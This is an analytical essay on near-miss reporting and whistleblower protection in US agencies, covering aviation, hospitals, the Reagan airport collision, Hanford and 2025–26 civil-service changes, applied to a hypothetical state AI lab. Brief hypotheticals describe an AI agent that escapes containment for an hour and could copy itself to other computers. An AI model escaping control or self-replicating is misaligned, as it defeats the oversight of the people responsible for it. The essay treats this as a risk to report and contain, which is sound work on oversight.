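These cases come from investigators who started with a failure and looked for its causes, so they provide little evidence of how often the same conditions exist in organisations that don't fail. If staff were afraid to report problems in half of all agencies, and this fear doubled the risk of a disaster, investigators would find frightened staff after two-thirds of disasters. They would find them after half of disasters if fear had no effect. The chance of finding them after at least four disasters out of five would be 46% if fear doubled the risk and 19% if it had no effect, so five cases are weak evidence either way.

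Problems also look much more obvious to investigators after an accident than they did beforehand. NASA's shuttle had 60 million parts, and engineers worried about many of them. Nobody holds an inquiry into a worry that came to nothing, so it is hard to know how often managers had ignored warnings as strong as Thiokol's without harm.

Vaughan tried to deal with this by comparing NASA with a public service that had mostly avoided disaster. Like NASA, American air traffic control was short of money and ran on tight schedules. It was in crisis in 1981, after President Reagan fired thousands of striking controllers. But controllers worked side by side in small teams, argued openly when they disagreed about who should take a plane, and had a union. In the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to help design new technology and procedures.

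They used that right in 2004, when the government merged radar facilities into a large new control room near Boston. The controllers could no longer hear one another, and supervisors couldn't reach them quickly enough. A group of controllers, managers and union representatives redesigned the room and changed how the two teams divided the airspace. Vaughan contrasts this with NASA, where engineers had less power and the same failure happened twice.

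Her comparison suggests that a government agency can handle bad news well, and that giving technical staff more power may help. But it covers only two organisations, and planes are a familiar technology, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment. A frontier AI model is more like the shuttle. Air traffic control has also had a catastrophe since she wrote, when a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

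Selection also distorts comparisons between governments and companies. After Challenger, the commission questioned everyone involved, and researchers can now read more than 9,000 pages of its interviews in the National Archives. The CDC published its advisers' criticism, and NASA published its Starliner report. Companies rarely have to disclose as much, and when their documents do come out, it is often through a lawsuit or an official investigation. That is how the public learned of the Ford memo that compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the value of the lives a redesign would save. A list of known cover-ups will therefore overrepresent governments, even if companies hide just as much.

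Several of these government failures happened partly inside companies. Boeing built Starliner, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers the night before the Challenger launch to satisfy their customer, NASA. The public knows what those managers said to each other that night only because their customer was the government.

The same bias affects evidence on whether punishment works. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public organisations, in which only two showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by the earlier examples, that officials calculate before breaking rules. But the review covered only misconduct, so it left out officials who weighed the costs and decided not to break the rules. If a manager at Marshall had phoned Aldrich about the O-rings and got the launch postponed until a warmer day,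 the review would have left that out too.

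## Why near misses are reported in some agencies and not in others

An agency can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from an inquiry into a fatal accident like Challenger or Columbia, but only if somebody reports the near miss and somebody else acts on the report. American pilots and other aviation workers send in about 10,000 reports a month about things that went wrong, including their own mistakes. At the CDC in 2014, news that a laboratory had shipped deadly bird flu took about six weeks to reach the director.

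### How aviation gets people to report

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

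The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that its power to punish people "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (AOPA, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*), so it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

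Suppose a pilot climbs past her assigned altitude and comes close to another plane. She fills out a form describing what happened, with her name and contact details on a strip, and sends it to NASA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days, and one may phone her for more detail. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt, keeping no copy. It removes anything from the report that could identify her or anyone else involved, and eventually destroys the original. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

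The receipt protects her if the FAA learns about the incident some other way, for instance from radar. The agency can still find that she broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule by accident;
- the incident involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
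- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports, and a regulation stops it using them to punish pilots. But NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes, which it passes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which it passes to the FAA and the accident investigators. Air traffic controllers can use NASA's form too, but most of their protection comes from a separate FAA programme.

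These rules make reporting worthwhile at a much lower chance of discovery. The engineer in the earlier example, whose AI agent escaped for an hour, was better off reporting it only if the chance of discovery was above 50%, because her lab would punish her for the report. If a suspension is 100 times as bad for the pilot as filling in the form, she is better off reporting whenever the chance of discovery is above 1%. But this works only because the FAA has other ways of catching her, such as radar. Without them, she would gain nothing from the waiver and would report only out of goodwill.

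In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. It received 106,087 in 2023, and by 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. Reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during the critical parts of a flight. Most alerts deal with smaller things. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA could not have forced the airport to do this, because it has no authority to correct safety problems itself.

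### Hospitals and pathogen laboratories

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, created a patient-safety centre in 1999 under James Bagian, a doctor and former astronaut. Staff report accidents and close calls to a patient-safety manager in their own hospital. The manager scores a close call by the harm it could have done, so one that might have killed a patient can lead to a full investigation. The investigating team looks for the causes without naming the staff involved, and a federal law keeps its findings confidential. The protection does not cover crimes, patient abuse or deliberately unsafe acts. In 2000 the VA also asked NASA to build an outside reporting system, modelled on the one in aviation, for staff who did not want to report inside the hospital.

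This made it safer for VA staff to admit a mistake in treatment, but not to admit missing a target. In 2014 investigators found that staff in Phoenix and at many other VA hospitals had hidden how long patients waited for appointments. Waiting times counted towards managers' performance ratings, so an honest figure could cost a manager money.

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are legally required to tell the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, as soon as they discover a theft, loss or release, and to file a written report within seven days. An accident that exposes a worker inside the laboratory counts as a release. Laboratories report well over a hundred releases in a typical year, most of which harm nobody.

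| System | Who receives the report | What reporting an honest mistake can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | Usually nothing, and it can cancel a penalty |
| VA hospitals | A manager in the same hospital | Officially nothing, but colleagues may work out who reported it |
| Pathogen laboratories | The regulator | The laboratory could lose its permission to work with the pathogen |

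A legal duty to report works best when the accident would be hard to hide, as when an exposed worker needs treatment, and much less well when a scientist working alone notices a torn glove. The duty also covers only the pathogens on an official list. A government could write a similar list of reportable incidents for its AI lab, but staff might then feel no obligation to report something strange that was not on it.

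### Why more reports can be a good sign

Counting each team's incident reports could mislead the head of a state lab about which team was safest. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson that shows why. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight hospital units by checking patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days across the units.

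Edmondson found that units that rated their nurse manager more highly had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74, though she had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

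Edmondson's explanation is that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors, and the correlations support this. Errors that the investigators knew about only because somebody volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the manager coached staff. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. But the study covered only eight units, and Edmondson says the data cannot separate how many errors people made from how many came to light. The error counts therefore don't show whether the open units were safer.

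If one team at a state lab had 20 incidents and reported 18, while another had 40 and reported 10, the more dangerous team would look safer. A director who gave bonuses for low incident counts would encourage the first team to report fewer of its incidents.

Failure to report errors can be very common. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 251 critical-care nurses in Iran. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They feared blame and punishment, and got no feedback when they did report.

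The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to honesty or safety. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline industry. ACSF, a foundation that runs a reporting programme for charter operators, received 210 reports in January and 146 in June, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). It suggested that the season, better safety or less willingness to report could explain the drop. To tell these apart, an organisation needs evidence that does not depend on people's willingness to report, such as patients' charts, radar or computer logs.

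### The collision near Reagan airport

Before an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, American aviation had both records and pilot reports of close calls there. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, later reviewed the records for *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). It found that airliners and helicopters near the airport came within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Over roughly the same years, pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters there.

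In many of the 15,214 encounters, the pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and were keeping clear of it, so the few dozen reports do not mean that pilots kept quiet about thousands of near misses. The FAA also had the information. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in March 2025 that it could have used the data at any time, FlightGlobal reported. She described the source as a voluntary reporting system, but the final report shows that the figure came from radar, so the FAA could have counted the encounters even if no pilot had filed a report.

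Nobody at the FAA was tracking near misses in the area. One of the agency's computer systems flagged 874 encounters there for review between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the encounters as a near collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls during that time.

The rate of cockpit collision warnings was also misleading. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Around Reagan, there were 13.9 of these warnings per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the device does not give them below about 900 feet, where landing airliners crossed paths with the helicopters. A state lab could be similarly misled if it judged a model by how rarely an automatic monitor raised an alarm, when the monitor didn't cover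 the agents doing the riskiest work.

After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers in the tower proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. A helicopter flying the route at its permitted height could pass about 75 feet below a plane landing on one of the runways. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the agency refused, partly because under its rules the word applied only to places on the ground.

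Some FAA staff were also afraid. One safety specialist would not talk to the investigators until she had retired, and then described incidents that had gone unreported despite a duty to report them. But the tower's controllers said they were comfortable using the confidential system, and they sent about 40 reports a year on all subjects. The FAA's larger failure at this airport was how it handled the information it had.

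In the Army, by contrast, investigators found that crews were generally not afraid to raise concerns but reported almost nothing. The Army's near-miss system recorded 24 events between October 2019 and February 2025, none of them near Reagan airport. Pilots in the brigade responsible filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision.

The helicopter crews may often have filed no report because they had not noticed anything wrong. The warning device sounded in the airliner, and the FAA had no process for telling the helicopter's crew afterwards. When one helicopter operator learned of these warnings, it changed its procedures. The Army helicopters' altimeters could also read about 100 feet too low. In the year or so before the collision, about half of the helicopter flights along that stretch of the route went above the height limit at least once, but the Army did not know this because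 it did not analyse its flight data. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions. The NTSB could not establish why pilots did not use the reporting system, and recommended that the Army ask them.

The board found that the accident's causes included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to act on data and recommendations, and mistakes by the helicopter's crew and the controllers on duty. It recommended a public database of close encounters and a system for promptly telling everyone involved in one. Aviation's reporting systems are still probably the best model for a state lab, because this was the first major crash of an American airliner since 2009, though it is impossible to know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

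### Reading a near miss as a success

People can also know about a near miss and learn the wrong lesson. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and both well above the one who had failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily changed their estimate of the odds.

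Suppose one AI model in ten has a dangerous flaw. In a given month, a flawed model has a 20% chance of a near miss and a 5% chance of a disaster, while a sound one has a 2% chance of a near miss and a 0.1% chance of a disaster. Someone who hears only that there was no disaster this month should lower their estimate of the chance that the model is flawed from 10% to about 9.6%. Someone who hears that there was a near miss should raise it to about 53%. If a manager records the near miss only as "no disaster", people who read the record will therefore think the model is slightly less likely to be flawed, when they should think it is much more likely.

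A follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), suggests that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. A state lab's incident form could ask what would have happened if nobody had noticed, which would make it harder to write that the agent "was contained without harm".

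These were mostly decisions about imaginary projects and hazards, but research on NASA's own records reached a similar conclusion. Madsen, Dillon and colleagues found that the agency was better at recording near misses when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project, according to Design World. NASA was recording few near misses when Columbia launched.

### What a state AI lab would need

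The most important condition for near-miss reporting is that reports go to a body outside the lab's chain of command that cannot fire the people who report and has no stake in the next launch. A safety office that answers to the lab's director would not qualify, nor would a ministry that had promised a model by the end of the year.

The receiver's staff would also need clearance to read classified reports. An engineer may be unable to explain how an agent escaped without describing a secret model, and sending that description to someone without clearance could be a crime. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, is a partial precedent. It cannot give orders, but its staff can see classified information, and the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. In 2018 the department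 restricted the board's access to information, and Congress had to change the law to restore it. A government should therefore write the receiver's access into law from the start.

Removing names from reports, as NASA does, would protect people less well at a lab. A report without names could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if only six people worked on a model, their managers could easily guess who wrote it. The lab would have to rely more on a promise not to punish honest mistakes, in keeping with a just culture, and on legal protection for those who report.

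If the lab copied aviation's exceptions to that promise, reports of possible crimes would go to prosecutors with the engineer's name attached. At a secret lab, an honest mistake with a model's weights might count as a possible crime, so engineers would have good reason not to report the most important incidents. The waiver should cover accidental security breaches but exclude deliberate leaks and sabotage.

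Whoever receives the reports should also see the lab's logs of what its agents do, so they can check whether a team with few reports really had few incidents.

Somebody with the power to make changes would have to answer each serious report in writing by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal. The controllers at Reagan had no right to such an answer. Whoever receives the reports should also be able to remove the secret details and warn other teams and private labs, so that they don't repeat the mistake, as TWA's crew did.

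These reporting systems would be too slow for an emergency. NASA's analysts take up to five working days to read a report, but an escaped AI agent could copy itself to other computers in minutes. The lab would also need emergency pauses that staff could trigger, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. An engineer who stopped a system and turned out to be wrong would need the same protection as someone who reported a near miss.

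## Whistleblower retaliation and protection in US federal agencies

Reporting systems like aviation's work when managers want to hear about mistakes. An employee whose managers are hiding a danger has to go over their heads, and whether she does may depend on how they can punish her. Retaliation, or penalising an employee for reporting wrongdoing or danger, has been illegal in most federal agencies since 1978. Congress strengthened the ban with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012.

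Suppose the Department of Energy runs a state AI lab and employs its engineers directly. One engineer finds that her manager has deleted failed safety tests from the file that the release committee will read.

### What the law protects

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the 1989 act protects an employee who reveals what she reasonably believes is a breach of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement or waste of money, an official's misuse of power, or "a substantial and specific danger" to the public's health or safety. She doesn't have to be right, as long as a disinterested observer who knew what she knew could reasonably reach the same conclusion. She also doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen.

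The engineer's case is fairly easy if a rule required the file to be complete. A colleague who simply thinks the model is too dangerous to release is in a weaker position, because the act doesn't protect disagreement with a policy. He would have to show a substantial and specific danger, and the authorities would ask how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how severe it would be. A flaw with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe at some unknown date clearly qualifies only on severity. A government could help him by turning the lab's safety limits into binding rules, since an employee who reports a broken rule doesn't have to show how dangerous the breach was.

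Before 2012, the appeals court that heard these cases had ruled that the law did not protect employees for telling a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing or for revealing something already known. An engineer who first raised the deleted tests with her manager would have had no protection. Congress overruled both decisions in 2012. It also made clear that an employee keeps her protection if she reports a problem by phone, while off duty or for bad motives. But people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still have to prove more than others, and a court might put some of a lab's safety staff in that group.

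An employee can make a protected disclosure to anyone, including a newspaper, unless a law specifically forbids it or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. In 2003 the air marshal Robert MacLean learned that the Transportation Security Administration planned to take marshals off overnight flights, despite a warning about hijackings. He told a reporter, and the agency reversed the plan. It later fired him for revealing information that its own regulations made secret. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, because the exception for disclosures forbidden by law does not cover those forbidden only by agency regulations.

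A state lab would probably classify much of its work, and the engineer could not safely take classified information to a newspaper. She could still go to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers, or to her department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The act would protect her for giving Congress classified information only if an agency outside the intelligence community had classified it and it revealed no intelligence sources or methods. So her right to warn Congress might depend on which department ran the lab.

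### How a complaint works

The Office of Special Counsel receives disclosures and investigates retaliation. If the engineer tells it about the deleted tests, the office has 45 days to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing. If it decides there is, the head of her department must investigate and normally report back within 60 days, and the Special Counsel sends the report to the president and Congress. The department therefore investigates itself, although outsiders see the findings. The two steps could take 105 days, roughly a quarter to a third of the 10 to 15 months before a frontier model goes out of date.

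If her manager then gives her a poor performance review, she can complain to the Office, which has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe he retaliated. It can negotiate with the department or take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member body that hears federal employees' appeals. If the Office drops the case or 120 days pass, she can go to the board herself. If the department had fired her, she could usually have gone to the board directly.

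She has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the bad review, even if it was not the main reason. She can prove this by showing that her manager knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. The department must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than hers, that it would have given her the same review anyway. The board considers how good the department's reasons were, whether officials had a motive to retaliate, and how they treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

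If the manager said he marked her down for missing three deadlines, but colleagues who missed as many got good reviews, the department would probably lose. If he had marked down everyone who missed deadlines, it might win even though he was furious with her.

An employee who wins a retaliation case can get her job and lost pay back, along with legal costs and damages. Either side can appeal to a federal court. These rules favour the employee on paper, but the Congressional Research Service notes that one federal court called the process a "procedural obstacle course".

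### How often people report wrongdoing and what happens to them

When Congress passed the 1989 act, its sponsor, Senator Carl Levin, cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which 70% of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. The share who kept quiet out of fear of reprisal rose from 20% to 37% between the two surveys.

In the board's own later surveys, the share of federal employees who said they had seen wrongdoing in the past year fell from about 18% in 1992 to 11% in 2010. In both years, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered threats or reprisals. Both surveys came after the 1989 act took effect, so they can't show whether it helped, but they do show that retaliation was still common two decades after Congress passed it. The surveys recorded employees' perceptions, and some may have mistaken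 an ordinary bad review for retaliation.

In the 2010 survey, employees said that saving lives would matter more than punishment or reward in deciding whether to report. They also cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about how it would treat them. People may exaggerate their courage in a survey, but the second finding fits the evidence from near-miss reporting, where staff often stop reporting because nothing is done. A state lab might therefore hear about more dangers by acting on reports than by adding legal protections.

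Few complaints succeed. In the early 2020s the Office of Special Counsel received roughly 3,000 to 4,000 complaints a year about prohibited personnel practices, a category that includes retaliation. It obtained around 400 favourable results a year, many of them settlements. Whistleblowers did much worse in court. According to the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, they won only three of more than 200 cases decided on the merits between 1994 and 2012 by the Federal Circuit, then the main appeals court for these disputes. Some of these complaints were surely weak, so the low rates don't show how often real victims of retaliation lose.

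The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in 2018 agencies dismissed about 1% of all probationary employees, but at least 10% of those who filed a whistleblower disclosure or a complaint of retaliation. People often complain after an agency has dismissed them, which must explain part of the gap.

Suppose that an engineer would lose 60 units from retaliation, that a third of people who report a danger suffer it, and that one victim in ten is fully compensated for the loss. Her expected loss from reporting is 18. Doubling the share of victims who win compensation would reduce it only to 16, but halving the rate of retaliation would reduce it to 9. A government should therefore put preventing retaliation ahead of compensating its victims. Compensation does little to deter managers, because the agency pays it. The Office of Special Counsel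 can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to discipline the manager, which gives him a much stronger reason not to retaliate.

### Intelligence staff and security clearances

If the military or an intelligence agency ran a state lab, many of the lab's staff would have weaker protection. The 1989 act does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) or several other intelligence agencies. The president can also exempt any other unit that mainly does intelligence work, but only before the unit penalises the employee. The FBI is exempt too, but the Department of Justice has had its own procedures for the bureau's whistleblowers since 1999 (Department of Justice, 2024).

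An intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting director of national intelligence did not send it on within seven days. Congress got it about three weeks late, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed and the press had reported the dispute. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. An engineer who complained about the director of a state lab in an intelligence agency might likewise depend on a senior official to pass her complaint on.

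A separate law bans retaliation against intelligence employees, but inspectors general handle their complaints, and employees have no right to go to the board. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an internal review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. Investigators had upheld one, after 742 days.

Managers can use security clearances to get around the ordinary law. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled, in the case of a labourer at a submarine base, that the board cannot review an agency's reasons for denying a clearance. Courts have since held that revoking one does not count as a "personnel action" under the 1989 act. If the engineer's manager can't lawfully fire her for reporting the deleted tests, he could tell the security office that she seemed unreliable. If the office revoked her clearance, the department could dismiss her because she could no longer do her job, and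 the board could check little more than whether the department had followed its own procedures.

She could complain to an inspector general, because a later law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in reprisal. Such complaints sometimes succeed. In October 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, upheld one against a Navy official who had recommended revoking a whistleblower's access to classified information (DoD OIG, *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, 2024). Three months later Trump fired Storch and more than a dozen other inspectors general. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

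### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

Private companies run most of the Energy Department's laboratories and nuclear sites, so most of the staff of a state AI lab at one of them would work for contractors. The 1989 act doesn't cover them, but another law protects employees of most federal contractors who report the kinds of wrongdoing the act lists. The Energy Reorganization Act also protects people who raise nuclear safety concerns, including employees of the department's contractors, as Safety+Health's *OMB completes review of proposed whistleblower rule* notes.

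Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer at URS, relied on the Energy Reorganization Act. URS was working under Bechtel to build a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that would turn radioactive waste from plutonium production for nuclear weapons into glass. He worried that the plant's tanks would not mix the waste properly. Solids could settle at the bottom and trap hydrogen, which might explode, or collect enough plutonium to start a nuclear chain reaction.

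Bechtel stood to earn a fee of several million dollars for resolving the mixing problem by the end of June 2010. Tamosaitis did not think it was resolved, and at the start of July he presented a list of about 50 outstanding concerns. "Walt is killing us," Bechtel's project director wrote to a URS manager, asking him to move Tamosaitis off the project. The next day URS told Tamosaitis to leave the site. It then gave him a basement office and little to do. The companies denied retaliating and said his work on the project was ending anyway.

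Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the outside overseer of the Energy Department's weapons sites. In 2011 the board concluded that managers at the plant had discouraged technical dissent. In 2012 the department stopped work on the main facility where the tanks would go, while engineers tried to solve mixing and other problems. His warning therefore did some good, but URS laid him off in 2013.

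He had complained to the Labor Department in 2010. When it did not decide within a year, he used his right to sue in federal court. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived his claim against URS and ruled that he could have a jury trial. In 2015, the company that had bought URS settled for $4.1 million without admitting fault. The Energy Department's inspector general had investigated but could not determine whether the companies retaliated, partly because the companies withheld more than 4,000 documents that they called legally privileged.

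Tamosaitis's case was one of the more successful ones, and it took five years. The department itself could have punished the contractor, but GAO reported in 2016 that the department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in twenty years. The pressure on Tamosaitis came from private managers trying to earn a fee the government had offered them, much as Thiokol's managers gave way to please NASA before the Challenger launch. A government that offered a contractor a bonus for finishing an AI model by a certain date would recreate these conditions.

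An engineer at a contractor-run AI lab could use the law Tamosaitis relied on only if her warning concerned nuclear safety. Otherwise, she would have to use the general law for contractors' employees, under which she would complain to the department's inspector general and could seek a jury trial if the department rejected her complaint or took too long. That law excludes contractors for intelligence agencies. Elsewhere, she would have one advantage over the civil servants who supervised her, because the 1989 act gives them no right to a jury.

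### The removals of 2025

The independence of the Special Counsel and the board matters most when an employee accuses people close to the president. By law, the president could remove the Special Counsel or a board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a board member, Cathy Harris, without alleging any of these. His administration argued that the Constitution lets the president remove officials who exercise executive power.

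Judges briefly reinstated both Dellinger and Harris. During those weeks Dellinger asked the board to protect recently hired staff after agencies dismissed them in large numbers, and Harris ordered the Agriculture Department to take back nearly 6,000 of them for 45 days. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit in March after an appeals court allowed his removal. The following month his former office dropped the complaints of other dismissed new hires. In May the Supreme Court allowed Harris's removal while her case continued, and in December an appeals court ruled that Trump had been entitled to fire her.

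Another member had retired, so Harris's departure left the board with one member and unable to decide appeals until October 2025. It had also lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, under presidents of both parties, and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. In total, it could not decide appeals for nearly two-thirds of the time between January 2017 and October 2025. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases, but if either side appealed to the board, the case waited for a quorum. An agency that had lost could delay the final decision for years by appealing.

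If the same thing happened at a state lab, the engineer would still have her legal rights, but her manager would know that nobody could enforce them for some time.

### Officials the president can fire at will

Senior career officials would probably approve launches at a state lab, and many such officials lost their job protection in June 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to move about 8,000 career employees into Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for jobs that influence policy. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reports that agencies can now discipline or dismiss these employees without advance notice or a chance to see the evidence and reply to it. The employees also can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

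The administration says the aim of Schedule Policy/Career is accountability. In his order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump notes that only about two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove one for seriously poor performance. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment policy, argues in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) that job protections also let officials obstruct an elected president. Jobs in the schedule remain open to people of any party, and OPM points out that Congress exempted policy-influencing posts from the usual dismissal procedures in 1978.

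About 94% of the 40,500 public comments on OPM's Schedule Policy/Career rule opposed it. Most of the affected officials are senior, but *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) found epidemiologists, physicians and other scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list of affected positions. The Defense Department was among the departments with the most listed positions. Bednar, a law professor, expects the administration to add more jobs later, since OPM had originally estimated that it would move 50,000 jobs.

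The change also affects whistleblowers. OPM maintains that most of these employees keep their protection against retaliation, because its rule requires every agency to write a policy against it. But an employee in the new category can no longer take a retaliation complaint to the Office of Special Counsel. It goes instead to her own agency's general counsel, who is often a presidential appointee and reports to the head of the agency. The National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) adds that she cannot appeal the decision to the board or the courts. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the remaining protection "merely symbolic" in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* and wants Congress to let these employees go straight to federal court and ask for a jury.

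| Who is complaining of retaliation | Where the complaint goes | Can a court review the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Career engineer at an ordinary department | Office of Special Counsel, then the board | Yes, on appeal from the board |
| Senior official in the new category | The agency's own general counsel | No, according to the rule's critics |
| Employee of an intelligence agency | An inspector general | Generally no |
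| Contractor's employee at an ordinary department | The department's inspector general | Yes, with a jury |

The administration's argument has some force for a state AI lab. A just culture has to punish recklessness, so a director must be able to remove an engineer for turning off safety checks. But the same power can be used against an official who refuses a launch. In an earlier example, an official deciding whether to approve a model with a 4% chance of disaster thought she had a 30% chance of losing her job if she refused. If job protection cut that 30% to below 4%, refusing would become the safer choice for her. Without that protection, a minister who wants the launch could easily pressure her to approve it.

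The order also told agencies to set aside a separate pool of bonuses for employees in the new category, which would make officials less cautious if a lab paid the bonuses for launches. A government could get the benefit of faster dismissals and avoid most of the danger by letting an independent body hear claims of retaliatory dismissal.

Unions and watchdog groups have sued to stop the policy. They argue that the affected jobs don't influence policy and that removing job protections without notice or a hearing violates the Constitution. Bednar thinks these arguments may persuade lower courts but will meet more hostility at the Supreme Court.

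### Appeals to the personnel office

In July 2026 OPM finalised rules under which it, rather than the board, decides appeals over layoffs, dismissals during probation, and findings that someone is unsuitable for federal work. The suitability appeals may matter most. Gilbert Employment Law (2026), a law firm, expected the proposed suitability rule, combined with another OPM proposal, to turn many ordinary disciplinary cases into suitability cases, and estimated that this might affect up to 30% of the board's appeals.

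OPM's main reasons are speed, consistency and cost. In its August guide, OPM (2026) points out that the board resolved only 55.8% of its cases within 120 days in the 2025 fiscal year. OPM aims to decide appeals, mostly from written documents, within 60 days of having the full record, or 120 days for layoffs. The comparison is a little unfair to the board, because the administration's mass dismissals sent it far more appeals than usual that year. OPM also promises to keep its adjudicators apart from anyone involved in the original decision.

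A faster decision helps an employee who has lost her salary, but it is less independent because the director of OPM works for the president and can reopen a decision before it becomes final. *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority*, from NADO, an association of regional development organisations, reports that employees will also lose the right to appeal a final decision to the Federal Circuit.

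A whistleblower can still take a retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel, so the new rules matter more when retaliation is hard to prove. Agencies must now give performance ratings more weight than length of service when they choose whom to lay off. An engineer given a poor review in retaliation could therefore lose her job a year later, when the connection with her disclosure would be harder to show. Employees still on probation can appeal a dismissal to the Office of Personnel Management only if it was for partisan reasons, marital status or something that happened before they were hired. Nearly everyone at a new lab might be on probation in its first year, when the staff would be setting its safety habits.

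### Secrecy agreements

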